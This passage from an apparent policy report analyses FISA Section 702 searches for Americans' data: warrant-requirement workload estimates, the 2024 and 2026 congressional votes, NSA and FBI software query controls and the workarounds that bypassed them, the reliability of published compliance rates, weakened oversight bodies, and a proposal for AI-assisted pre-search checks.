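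The second row uses the 28% from FBI's *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026). That figure includes searches that returned only information about messages, such as phone numbers and times. A rule that protected only the contents of messages would require fewer orders, but the FBI doesn't publish the share of searches that return contents. The ten terms per person in the third row come from an example in ODNI's report and are not a measured average. The last row leaves out the NSA's searches of non-content data.

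The FBI's way of counting batch jobs also inflates its total. If 1 of 50 terms in a batch belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as U.S. person queries. A judge could cover such a batch in one order, or rule only on the American's term. But even without batch searches, the total would be at least 3,900 terms.

Requiring an order for every search term would overwhelm the court as it now works. Requiring one for every search that returns something looks difficult but possible. The court would have received about 2,300 requests in 2025, including that year's 257 individual applications, which is 1.7 times the 1,372 applications it received in 2017. Congress could add judges or staff. The government's lawyers might become the bottleneck first if each request took as much preparation as an application to monitor someone for 90 days. But a request to read three emails that the government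 already holds could reasonably be much shorter.

These estimates assume that agents would keep searching as they did in 2025, which is unlikely because a warrant rule would discourage some searches, as earlier restrictions seem to have done. The workload argument was far stronger in 2023, when the FBI used 57,094 U.S. person search terms, more than 160 times the number of probable-cause orders that year.

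### The votes

Those were the latest full-year figures in April 2024, when the House of Representatives voted on a warrant requirement as an amendment to the bill that became RISAA. The question divides both parties, and the amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212. One more vote in favor would have added the requirement to the House bill, although the Senate would still have had to accept it.

Members of Congress tried again in 2026 to require a warrant for access to Americans' information obtained under Section 702, with at least three bills (S. 3893 and S. 4082 in the Senate and H.R. 7901 in the House). The Trump administration asked for an extension without changes. Sledge reported that Democratic support for renewing the law collapsed for a time after the president chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. Two days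 before the law lapsed in June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let Section 702 expire.

The dispute is now about when Congress should restore Section 702 as well as whether searches for Americans should require a court order. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary from December 4, describes a November letter in which the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law and warned that delay would endanger lives. On November 12, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups urged Congress not to add an extension to the annual defence bill during final negotiations. They asked for "a warrant or other court order" before the government searches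 Americans' private communications. As of November 18, the negotiators hadn't decided whether the bill would include Section 702.

Democrats are due to take control of both chambers from Republicans in the new Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

If Congress passes nothing before the current court approval expires in March 2027, something like a warrant rule may take effect anyway. The Congressional Research Service expects that, without Section 702, the government would probably need individual court orders to search the collected data for Americans.

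## Building the rules into the search software

The FBI never applied for the court orders that Section 702(f)(2) required, and its software didn't reliably stop agents from reading the messages without an order. A rule is harder to break if the search system blocks forbidden searches. The NSA tried this in 2009 with a database of phone records, and the FBI added a series of controls to its systems between 2019 and 2024.

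### The NSA's list of approved numbers

From May 2006 the FISC let the NSA collect call records in bulk, in the programme that Edward Snowden's leak exposed seven years later. The records showed who had called whom, when, and for how long. Nearly all of them concerned people the FBI wasn't investigating, and the court allowed the collection partly because a strict rule limited searches. Analysts could search the records for a phone number only if the NSA had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to certain terrorist groups. For an American number, an NSA lawyer also had to confirm that the suspicion didn't rest only on activities the First Amendment protects.

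Approval mattered because one search could reach many people. Suppose the NSA approves the number of a suspected terrorist courier in Karachi. The analyst can look up every number in contact with the courier's, then those numbers' contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If the courier has phoned the trader in Istanbul, Dana Cole is two steps away and her sister is three.

A review by the NSA (2009) describes a reference list of these decisions, which in January 2009 contained about 27,000 approved numbers and 63,000 unapproved ones. The NSA also kept a separate alert list, which it compared with the incoming call records every day to help analysts decide what to look at first. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the alert list, about 11%, were approved, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of March 2.

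Some NSA staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" records, not those still arriving. The court pointed out that the NSA decided when to archive a record, so this reading would have made the rule optional.

The court hadn't known about the problem because the government had described the alert list inaccurately since August 2006. An NSA lawyer drafted the description and asked colleagues to check that it was all true. Nobody corrected it, and the government repeated it in every later report through December 2008. The U.S. government conceded in its *Memorandum of US* (2009) that the description was inaccurate and that the court's order hadn't allowed the NSA to use the list in this way. The NSA added that no single person there had fully understood the system's technical design.

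### From a warning to a gate

The NSA first tried adding a warning to its search tool. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records without realizing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the rule. The NSA suspended their access until they had more training. It also changed the tool so that analysts had to switch on access to the phone records and acknowledge that they were doing so.

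One analyst never installed the new version of the search software and searched for five unapproved numbers. Two others broke the rule between December 2008 and January 2009, even though the new version was fully in use. The court put their total at 280 numbers. Emptywheel's *Working Thread Section 215 Dragnet Document Dump Part II* (2013) reproduces a government filing that refers to 280 queries instead. The NSA's review counted 14 different numbers and three analysts over a slightly longer period, so the 280 probably includes many repeated searches.

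In its March order, the court concluded that the rules had "never functioned effectively". According to the ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013), the court required the NSA to seek its approval case by case before searching, except to protect against an imminent threat to life. The court approved the first batch of numbers on March 17.

The NSA also added a software gate, the Emphatic Access Restriction, to its main database of phone records. If an analyst entered an unapproved number, the software would not trace its contacts. The earlier mistakes had usually happened because analysts didn't know which database a search would reach, and the gate worked even then. emptywheel infers from a later description of the system that analysts learned a number was unapproved when the gate rejected it. If so, an analyst who entered an unapproved number by mistake got a failed search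 rather than committing a violation.

The NSA's internal audits found no further violations by its authorized analysts between March 17 and the review in June. But that was only three months, and the court was approving the numbers throughout, so the result can't be credited to the software alone. In August the government said it expected to ask the court to let the NSA approve numbers again. The NSA regained that power, but the court took it back in 2014, and Congress ended the bulk programme the following year. Software like this can enforce a judge's list or the agency's own list equally well, so a rule for it has to specify who decides what goes on the list.

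### What the gate could not stop

The gate would have accepted a wrongly approved number. Between May 2006 and February 2009, the NSA marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved without the required lawyer's review. It loaded about 600 of them to get the programme started, having already reported them to the FBI and CIA. It added the other 2,400 or so after reporting them to other agencies. About 1,000 of those got onto the list through a mistake in a bulk upload and stayed there for six days.

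These errors spread when the NSA tried to repair the alert list. In January 2009 it replaced the list with the approved numbers from its reference list, which still included the 600 that no lawyer had reviewed. Of those 600, 46 triggered alerts before the NSA shut the alert process down four days later.

The gate also controlled only one way into the data. The biggest violation came from the alert process, which compared numbers with records as they arrived, so a gate on searches of the stored records would not have prevented it. Another tool showed analysts how often a number appeared in the NSA's databases. From 2006 to February 2009, it searched the phone records for unapproved numbers, sometimes for staff who had no permission to use those records. It combined the results with other data, so analysts couldn't tell where the information came from. The NSA fixed this by revoking the digital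 certificate that let automated tools into the phone records.

Another database held the details of individual calls. The NSA's compliance office didn't learn that it existed until January 2009, and the gate still didn't cover it that June. Past searches of this database went unchecked until sample audits, which found nothing improper.

The gate also didn't control what happened to the results of a permitted search. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government told the court in June 2009 that the NSA had uploaded some results to a database other agencies could use. In September, after the review was complete, the NSA reported several more cases of mishandled data.

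The NSA found many of these problems by following the phone records through its systems and checking 248 components against 93 requirements. Its earlier oversight had focused mainly on what analysts did and left out much of what the software did automatically. In its *Report of the United States* (2009), the Department of Justice told the court that the review had found several serious violations, although the NSA had met many of the requirements.

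### The FBI's controls, one by one

The FBI couldn't simply copy the NSA's gate. Software can check whether a phone number is on a list, but whether a search for Cole is proper depends on what the agent knows about her and why he is searching. Most of the FBI's controls therefore require the user to answer questions or get someone else's approval. The table draws on the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's account of who was responsible for each control.

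| Date | Control | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Users give a reason, usually from a menu, before seeing messages found with an American's details | The court, through its 2018 ruling |
| June and August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in | Justice Department leaders |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer approves batch jobs of 100 or more queries | The FBI |
| Autumn 2021 | Users write the reason in their own words | The FBI, after the court criticized the menu |
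| March 2022 | Senior officials or lawyers approve searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and some others | Justice Department leaders |
| September 2023 | Users write the reason before running the search, and lawyers approve every batch job | The FBI |
| April 2024 | A supervisor or lawyer approves every U.S. person query, except when it could help prevent death or serious injury | Congress, through RISAA |

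Because so many changes came close together, the Inspector General didn't try to measure the effect of each. Some effects are still clear from how the software works. Until September 2023, for example, a user could run a search first and give the reason afterwards. NSD found that some people had used workarounds to open the results without giving a reason. The FBI closed these workarounds by asking for the reason before the search.

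The free-text box probably helped too, because an agent who has to explain why Cole's emails would contain foreign intelligence has to think about whether they would. The share of reviewed searches that broke the query standard fell after 2021, but users also got new guidance and training at about the same time.

The FBI ran 3,171,012 U.S. person queries between January and June 2021, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Over the next six months, when it switched to opting in, it ran only 223,041, a fall of 93%. But almost all of the first-half queries came from one user's batch jobs on possible hacking victims, and the rule requiring lawyers' approval for large batch jobs also began that June.

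The 93% fall shows very little about the effect of opting in, because so much depends on what "almost all" means. If the batch jobs made up 90% of the first number, there were about 317,000 other searches, and the fall to 223,041 was only 30%. If they made up 95%, there were about 159,000 other searches, and that number then rose.

A comparison that skips 2021 is more useful. The FBI ran 852,894 U.S. person queries in the year to November 2020 and 119,383 in the year to November 2022, a fall of 86%. The court thought the opt-in requirement was the only apparent explanation for the sharp drop in the three months after the change. The requirement surely explains much of the fall, because users who don't opt in can't search Section 702 data by accident. But the approval rule for batch jobs also contributed, and the new requirement to write down reasons may have too. The fall doesn't mean that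 FBI staff looked up 86% fewer Americans, because an employee checking on a burglary victim, for example, can still search the FBI's other files.

Compliance in batch jobs improved, but the cause is uncertain. NSD found tens of thousands of improper queries in batch jobs from 2019 to 2021. After September 2023, when every batch job needed a lawyer's approval, the Inspector General counted only two that broke the query standard. The number of approved jobs also dropped from 11 in the summer of 2023 to 1 that autumn. But that September the FBI also removed Section 702 data from the search system in which staff had been running batch jobs, so some of the drop may have come from losing a convenient tool.

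### Typing in the lawyer's name

RISAA lets supervisors approve U.S. person queries, but the FBI has so far left this to lawyers. Suppose an agent wants to search for Cole. He fills in a form and sends it to a lawyer in his field office, who approves it. He then opens the search system, marks Cole's email address as an American's, and writes his reason. He can't continue until he enters the lawyer's name and the date of approval.

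The software seems to accept any name and date an agent enters. The Inspector General's account gives no sign that it checks the entry against the form or asks the lawyer to confirm it. Staff suggested building the approval forms into the system, but the system is too old for that. It reminds an agent who has forgotten about approval, but it wouldn't stop one who typed in a lawyer's name without asking the lawyer.

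The FBI's internal auditors check afterward, each week, whether the person named was allowed to give approval and whether the search terms match the form. If the form is missing, they ask the agent for it. The Justice Department then reviews the searches separately. These checks can catch a false entry, but by then the agent may have read Cole's messages.

In the year after RISAA, NSD found 49 searches that met the query standard but lacked a lawyer's approval. The FBI ran 23 of them in the first two months, when it was still adding the new prompts. NSD also found 37 searches that broke the standard only because of a typing error, and 12 in which the user left out limits the lawyer had approved, such as searching only one type of case. A system that copied the search terms and limits from the approved form could have prevented most of these mistakes.

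Another seven searches concerned the news media and needed the Deputy Director's approval, as the user correctly noted on the form. A lawyer approved the form without reminding the user to get that approval, and the user then failed to mark the searches as sensitive in the system. The user's note on the form didn't help because the software couldn't read it.

The FBI has a stronger control for searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. If a user selects that purpose, the system blocks the search. When a lawyer approves one of the few exceptions, technical staff run the search and pass on the results. This is much better than a typed name, because the agent who wants the results can't run the search himself. But it still depends on the agent choosing the right purpose from the menu.

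Human approvers can also refuse searches for reasons that software would struggle to judge. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, sent some sensitive requests back for narrowing and turned down a few, in some cases because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. The FBI keeps no record of refused requests and rejected the Inspector General's recommendation to start one, so nobody can calculate how often the Deputy Director refuses. Sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, which the FBI attributed to operational need and to staff getting used to the rules.

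### Ways around the prompts

The extra steps for searches about Americans still depend on how users label their search terms. In 2021 NSD found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label, and in over 90% of them the user had marked an American's details as a foreigner's. Most such errors seem to have been careless, often in large batch jobs. But at least one employee used the wrong label on purpose to see the results without writing a reason.

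The software itself contained another way around the prompts. Since 2014 the FBI's main system had included a "participants filter", which listed everyone in contact with a target. An agent who had searched for the Istanbul trader could pick Cole from the list and read her messages with the trader. This was in effect a new search for an American, but the system didn't require a reason or an approval and kept no record of it.

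NSD does not have its own access to the system. NSD noticed the filter in August 2024 while visiting a field office, and later concluded that using the filter counted as a query. In February 2025 it told the FBI to switch the filter off. The FBI turned it back on later that year, after adding the usual prompts and records.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thinks the harm to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already found. That view is reasonable if the first search was proper, but the filter still made it much easier to pick out one American's messages. Nobody can say how often agents used it. The FBI had spent years improving the prompts on its search page while the filter ran searches without them, much as the NSA's automated tool had done.

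### Searches that agents may not be running

The annual counts show how much less the FBI now searches for Americans.

| Year to November | FBI U.S. person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The number of FBI searches fell by 95% from 2022 to 2024. More than half of that drop came before the year RISAA passed. The court saw the decline as a sign that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General they were very worried that agents had stopped running searches they should run and might miss a threat.

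They suggested three reasons: the paperwork, tiredness with repeated audits, and fear of punishment. Since June 2023 the FBI has suspended access to FISA data for employees who search negligently, which some staff call "FISA jail". Repeat cases bring heavier consequences.

The evidence for this fear is secondhand. None of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, though several had heard that colleagues were. Penalties have been rare. The FBI found negligence in six of the more than 800 cases it decided between June 2023 and November 2024. But an investigation can take months, and the FBI may suspend an employee's access while it lasts. An agent could reasonably want to avoid that even if he expected to be cleared.

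The small rise in U.S. person queries in 2025 doesn't prove that agents have regained their confidence. Queries run in batch jobs increased from 673 to 3,486, which is more than the whole rise. If nearly all of the batch queries counted as U.S. person queries, those that agents ran one at a time fell from about 4,800 to 3,900. Some of the batch queries were for evidence that prosecutors had to hand over in court cases, and such searches do little to find new threats.

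Since June 2023, one medium-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Staff there told the Inspector General that the lawyers could handle the work and that agents liked having a record to protect them if someone later questioned a search. One office may not be typical, but its experience suggests that agents mind strict approval less when it also protects them.

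More software could make the problem worse. The FBI's auditors developed a "Query Assistant", planned for launch in August 2025, which rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and gives the reasons. Some FBI staff feared that agents would drop a good search rated high risk instead of fixing its wording or asking a lawyer. Almost everyone interviewed preferred the idea of a practice system where mistakes wouldn't count as violations.

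To find out whether agents are missing useful searches, the FBI could take a random sample of its national security investigations, ask lawyers which searches for Americans the facts would have justified, and check how many of those the agents ran. Running the rest would show what the agents had missed. As of October 2025, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had studied why the number of searches for Americans fell.

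## What the compliance rate counts and what it misses

By the official count, nearly 99% of the FBI's searches for Americans now follow the rules. The count comes from logs that the FBI's own software keeps, so it leaves out searches the software never logged, such as the ones agents ran through the participants filter. It also leaves out searches for Americans that agents labeled as searches for foreigners.

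### How reviewers find violations

RISAA gave the Justice Department 180 days to review each search that the FBI labels as a U.S. person query. NSD's lawyers work from logs that the FBI sends them every week. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a log entry shows the search term, the date, who ran the search, and the reason that person wrote down. A lawyer decides whether the reason meets the query standard and whether the agent followed the other rules. If the entry leaves a question, the lawyer looks at the notes of the FBI's internal auditors, who review the same searches separately, and then emails the agent or the field office's lawyer.

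NSD reviews only a sample of the searches that the FBI labels as searches for foreigners. In the year after RISAA, NSD lawyers reviewed 18 field offices and one headquarters division, looking at 60 to 90 days of searches in each. They also drew one random sample from across the FBI. These reviews go deeper than the weekly ones because NSD interviews the people who ran the searches and sends out questionnaires. But NSD told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that it planned to review four of the largest offices only every other year and the rest every three or four years.

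When NSD concludes that a search broke the rules, FISC Rule 13(b) requires it to notify the court in writing. NSD consults the FBI's lawyers first. The government also sends the court quarterly reports and gives Congress a summary twice a year. The FBI reports some violations itself. In the first year after RISAA, three field offices reported four improper searches to NSD.

### Why the published rates differ

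The Inspector General gives the fullest figures. Between April 20, 2024, and April 20, 2025, NSD reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as U.S. person queries, and found that 127 of them violated the querying procedures. Of those, 68 failed the query standard. The other 59 met the standard but violated another rule, usually the one requiring a lawyer's approval. The compliance rate is 98.6% counting all violations, or 99.3% counting only failures to meet the query standard.

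The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court published two more rates in its March 2025 opinion, both for the query standard alone. The table shows them alongside the Inspector General's figures.

| Searches reviewed | Period | What had to be right | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,089 labeled as U.S. person queries | April 2024 to April 2025 | All querying rules | 127 | 98.6% |
| The same 9,089 | April 2024 to April 2025 | Query standard only | 68 | 99.3% |
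| 4,732 labeled as U.S. person queries | From April 2024, as reported to the court by mid-March 2025 | Query standard only | 31 | 99.3% |
| 19,364 in 17 field divisions | August 2023 to October 2024 | Query standard only | 171 | 99.1% |
| 10,667 labeled as searches for foreigners | April 2024 to January 2025 | All querying rules | 149 | 98.6% |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cites the Inspector General for a compliance rate of 98.66% in the year after RISAA, but 127 failures in 9,089 searches gives 98.60%, a difference of about five searches. The Board also gives 98.5% for April to November 2024. A slightly lower rate makes sense for that period because it includes the first weeks after RISAA, when staff most often forgot the new approval step. A rate of 98.9% would match the court's September 2024 opinion, in which about 1.1% of the searches NSD had reviewed failed the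 query standard.

Most of the 68 failures were minor. More than half were typing errors, and NSD found that the agent lacked the facts to justify the search in only 18 cases. Those 18 were about 0.2% of the searches counted, a large improvement on the years when the FBI searched for 19,000 campaign donors at once.

It is harder to say how steadily the FBI improved. The share of reviewed searches that failed the query standard was about 1.8% in the court's April 2023 opinion, 4.2% a year later, 1.1% in September 2024 and 0.9% in March 2025. The rise to 4.2% may reflect a few people's mistakes more than a change across the FBI. From December 2023 to May 2024, the FBI's overall error rate was 5.29%, but it would have been 1.61% without one analyst who misunderstood the rules. One of the 17 field divisions in the table produced 46 of the 171 failures, although it ran only 396 of the 19,364 searches.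 A rate based on a sample of offices therefore depends heavily on which offices NSD visits.

Repeated searches also affect the rate, because the 9,089 searches include repeats of the same term. If an agent has good reason to search for Dana Cole and does so every week, with approval, the agent adds 52 compliant searches to the year's figures, while an agent who makes one unjustified search for a burglary victim adds one noncompliant one. The share of Americans whom the FBI searched for improperly could therefore be higher or lower than the share of searches that were improper.

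### Three conclusions from one audit

The Inspector General, the oversight board's staff and the FISC all concluded that the FBI's compliance had improved. They relied largely on the same NSD reviews. The Inspector General accepted NSD's decisions about which searches were lawful without re-examining individual searches. The board's staff took their main figures from the Inspector General, and the court took its figures from NSD's reports. If NSD has been too lenient, all three conclusions are too favorable.

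NSD's lawyers found many of the earlier violations and reported them to the court, which is good reason to trust NSD. But NSD also represents the government before that court, has no access of its own to the FBI's search systems, and learns about each search mainly from the FBI.

Suppose the agent searching for Cole writes that a shipping clerk saw her put false labels on a crate. That reason meets the standard, but the log entry would look the same if the clerk had never said it. The FBI's auditors gather some records from other FBI databases, so they might notice that the clerk's statement is missing. Still, somebody outside the Justice Department should test how often reviewers miss false reasons like this one.

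The test wouldn't need many searches. An outside reviewer could take 300 at random from those NSD had passed and compare each with the FBI's case file. If the reviewer found no mistakes, NSD's error rate would very likely be below 1%. The Inspector General's office could do this, since it did something similar when it compared surveillance applications with their Woods Files.

### Americans under a foreigner's label

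If an agent labels a search for Cole as a search for a foreigner, the search is left out of the group of 9,089, and NSD can find it only by sampling. In its samples from the first year after RISAA, NSD found 66 searches mislabeled this way, or 0.6% of the searches it examined. One employee who relied on outdated guidance had run 37 of them.

The wrong label usually meant that the search skipped the safeguards for Americans. In the field office reviews, NSD found 64 mislabeled searches. In 57 of these, the agent had no approval. In the other seven, the agent had obtained approval and then picked the wrong label by mistake.

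Even a low error rate could matter if the FBI searches for foreigners much more often than for Americans. Suppose it labels 100,000 searches a year as being for foreigners. If 0.6% of those labels were wrong, about 600 of the searches would be for Americans, and NSD would never look at most of them. Excluding the errors of the employee who used outdated guidance, the rate would be about 0.26%, or 260 searches. Neither number would mean a return to the abuses of 2019, but both are larger than the 127 violations in the official count. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said in March 2025 that the FBI still needed to keep more accurate records of whom it was searching for.

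### The filter that left no record

The participants filter was a bigger gap because it left no records for NSD to sample. Agents could use it to pick out Cole's messages with the Istanbul trader without giving a reason, getting approval or leaving a log entry.

The FBI had added the filter four years before Congress required a record of every U.S. person search term. NSD's lawyers sometimes watch FBI staff use the system during field office reviews, and they noticed the filter during one in August 2024. They told the FISC, which asked for further reports.

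After studying the software with the FBI's technical staff, NSD concluded in February 2025 that choosing a name from the list ran a new search, using that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the old results. Each use of the filter therefore had to meet the same rules as any other search.

The FBI switched the filter off that month and turned it back on later in 2025, after NSD approved a version that logs each use.

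Nobody can count the earlier uses of the filter. NSD thought that "most, but not necessarily all" of them would have met the query standard if the first search met it, because the filter narrowed a set of messages the agent could already read. NSD found no sign that agents had used the filter to look for journalists or for evidence of ordinary crimes, but it couldn't rule that out.

### Whether the filter undoes the improvement

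The oversight board's staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, but the Brennan Center's one-page briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the drop in searches reported for 2024 is based on incomplete data and that the public can't take the reported rise in compliance at face value.

One of these views is about harm and the other is about statistics, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose agents used the filter 1,000 times to pick out Americans during the year after RISAA. None of these uses had the required approval, so all would count as violations of the querying procedures. Adding them to the official figures would give 1,127 violations in 10,089 searches and lower the compliance rate from 98.6% to 88.8%. But if 900 of them met the query standard, the rate for that standard would fall only from 99.3% to 98.3%.

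The Brennan Center is therefore right that the 98.6% figure is unreliable for that year. The 99.3% figure is more reliable if NSD is right that most uses would have met the standard.

The criticism of the falling search numbers is weaker. The filter was available both before and after the fall, and its uses are missing from the counts for both periods. To cancel the drop from 2023 to 2024, agents would have had to increase their use of the filter for Americans by over 51,000, which seems unlikely. A smaller shift is plausible, though, because the filter became more attractive once ordinary searches needed a lawyer's approval.

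Like the filter, automatic alerts in another FBI system may have queried Section 702 data unnoticed. The alerts marked items as empty, but some of these were emails that had no text and still contained details of the sender and recipient. The marks could lead the FBI to keep data for longer than the rules allow. The FBI switched off the empty-item alert in October 2024 but can't tell how much data it kept too long. The court thought the effect on privacy was probably small.

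### The secret ruling of March 2026

The FISC renewed the Section 702 certifications on March 17, 2026, but the judge also objected to filtering tools. The ruling is still secret, so the public knows about its contents only from press reports and members of Congress.

According to an April 9 New York Times report, later quoted in The American Prospect (2026), the objection concerned tools that agencies had built to let analysts "process messages". A person familiar with the ruling told the Times that it barred the FBI, CIA and NSA from using filters to examine the messages of specific people in contact with foreigners, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Brennan Center, summarizing reports in the Times and the Washington Post, wrote that the FBI had been using another filter similar to the one it shut off in 2025, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that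 the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

If these accounts are right, the problem now extends beyond one old FBI system, and the 2025 search counts for all three agencies would be incomplete. NSD would also have accepted a tool that a judge then found unlawful, which would weaken the case for relying on NSD's judgment alone. The press reports don't make clear how the tool relates to the rebuilt participants filter, which logs each use and prompts the user for a reason.

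The oversight board's staff published their favorable report on April 2, two weeks after the ruling. They described the NSA's and CIA's compliance as consistently high. But they had assessed the program under the procedures approved in 2025, and their public report doesn't discuss the ruling.

The government may have a reasonable argument that once an analyst has lawfully retrieved 500 messages, asking a lawyer before each click that narrows the list could slow the work without protecting much. That argument is strongest when the first search was narrow and weakest when it returned thousands of messages from hundreds of people. A senator said in a floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record, that the ruling had found "deficiencies" in searches for Americans and that the administration was appealing. The status of the appeal is unclear.

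### The fight to publish it

Congress received the ruling in April, while it was debating whether to renew Section 702. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the government to release it within 15 days, in a letter quoted in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office. The government missed that deadline, according to *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress. In June, Wyden left a classified letter describing the court's findings in a secure Senate office and urged colleagues to read it before they voted.

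The legal deadline came later, on September 13, because the government has 180 days to review such rulings for release. The year before, it met the deadline when ODNI published the March 18, 2025, opinion on September 12, after 178 days. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that this time the deadline passed without a release.

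In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff asked the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General to explain the delay by November 6 and to name the officials responsible, according to a WIRED account relayed in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026). Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The government might instead have missed the deadline to protect a sensitive technique, but it could remove the technical details and still publish the court's legal reasoning, as it has with earlier opinions.

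EPIC requested the ruling in October under the Freedom of Information Act. When EPIC sued on November 24, ODNI hadn't answered and the ruling was still secret.

A separate lawsuit concerns the FBI's records of Section 702 violations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reported in April that the FBI had withheld 14 pages in full. It also complained that the FBI had finished reviewing the records on March 23 but released none for more than two weeks. The delay fell in the weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, when members of Congress could have used the records.

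### Fewer reviewers

Several of the bodies that check FBI searches have weakened since 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had enough members to vote when it approved its latest study of Section 702 in December 2024. When the staff published it in April 2026, they listed only one member, Beth Williams, and the Board could no longer vote on the findings.

The FBI's audit office has lost its independence within the FBI and some of its standing. Its Assistant Director resigned in April 2025, the month after staff learned that the FBI would abolish the post, and the office then moved into the Inspection Division. The Inspector General found that the office's national security unit had three FBI employees and three contract auditors, and that the contract would end in 2026. The office had put forward candidates for some vacancies, but a government hiring freeze stopped them from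 joining. The oversight board's staff, who counted seven auditors, reported that the move hadn't changed the office's work.

NSD can make up for much of this while it keeps reviewing every search labeled as a U.S. person query. But RISAA's requirement to do so was due to end on April 20, 2026. The Inspector General urged NSD to continue even if the requirement lapsed. The FBI replied that it would keep working with NSD to review all these searches, but later FBI leaders could drop that commitment.

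The Inspector General also asked to interview Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025 and took over approving searches about politicians and journalists. Bongino declined, and the Inspector General did not try to compel him to testify, mainly because his time in the post barely overlapped with the year under review.

Weaker reviews can make the compliance rate look better. Suppose 3% of searches break the rules and reviewers catch half of them. The published rate is 98.5%. If staff cuts mean that reviewers catch only a third, the rate rises to 99%, although agents are behaving as before. Comparing the next few years' rates with the 2025 figures therefore requires knowing how many people were checking and what they looked at.

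### Checking searches as they happen

Software could take over some of the checking. RISAA required ODNI to study whether the FBI could monitor compliance in near real time. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the May 2025 study concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to deploy the technology within a year.

The FBI already has part of what it would need for a live monitor. Soon after RISAA passed, the FBI's audit office introduced a dashboard that lets lawyers and managers review recent searches and produce reports. A live monitor would also spot problems without waiting for someone to look. If an agent marked Cole's Ohio phone number as a foreigner's, for example, the monitor could flag it at once, and a lawyer could step in before the agent had read much.

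A monitor that read only the existing logs would still have missed the participants filter. To catch it, the monitor would have needed a record of every request the software sent to the database, including those that didn't come from the search page. The filter's requests would then have stood out, because they contained an American's email address but had no written reason or approval attached.

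Recording every database request would be difficult to add to the FBI's main system. Staff described the system to the Inspector General as "antiquated" and "brittle", and some changes to it are impossible. The FBI plans to replace it but had set no firm date as of October 2025. The oversight board's staff have asked for enough money to rebuild the FBI's FISA systems as part of an update planned for 2026. Building the recording into the new system from the start would be much easier, and the FBI could give NSD its own access at the same time.

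## What an AI would have to confirm before a search

If the FBI replaces its old search system, the new one could check each request before running it, and an AI could do much of the checking. The AI would have to confirm that the court's approval of the Section 702 programme was in force, that it allowed the particular search, and that the agent had followed the rules that came with it. Checking only for a valid court order would achieve little, because the FBI ran its improper searches of Section 702 data while the approval was in force.

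### Seven questions

The AI would need to answer seven questions in order. It could answer some by reading a record, but others require judgment, and careful lawyers could disagree about them.

| Question | What the AI does | Look-up or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does this action need authorization? | Decides whether the action counts as collecting, searching or sharing | Judgment, unless the rule defines these precisely |
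| 2. What kind? | Chooses between an individual order, the court's approval of a programme, an internal approval, or a combination | Mostly look-up, once the AI knows whom the search concerns and why |
| 3. Does it exist, and is it in force? | Finds the document and its start and end dates | Look-up |
| 4. Is it genuine? | Compares it with the issuer's own record | Look-up, if the issuer provides one |
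| 5. Does it cover this person, account, time and purpose? | Compares the request with the document | Look-up for account and usually time, judgment for person and purpose |
| 6. Has the agent met its conditions? | Checks approvals, limits and the facts behind the agent's reason | Look-up for approvals and limits, judgment on whether the facts are enough |
| 7. What should the AI record? | Saves the request, the documents, its answers and the outcome | Automatic |

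If a look-up fails, for example because an order has expired, the AI should refuse the search. If a question needs judgment, the AI should point out the problem and leave the decision to an FBI lawyer. It should record refusals as well as approvals, because the FBI currently keeps no record of the sensitive searches its Deputy Director turns down.

The FBI's auditors already ask some of these questions after a search, and their "Query Assistant" does a little of this checking beforehand. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the tool detects details that probably belong to an American, such as Social Security and U.S. passport numbers, and prompts the user to confirm the label if it looks wrong. It can also compare a proposed search with past violations. But it is a training tool and doesn't control whether the search runs.

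### One request, three ways

Suppose that on December 7, 2026, the FBI agent who has the shipping clerk's tip about false labels asks the AI to find what Dana Cole has written since September about pumps bound for Istanbul. What the AI has to confirm depends on where the agent wants it to search.

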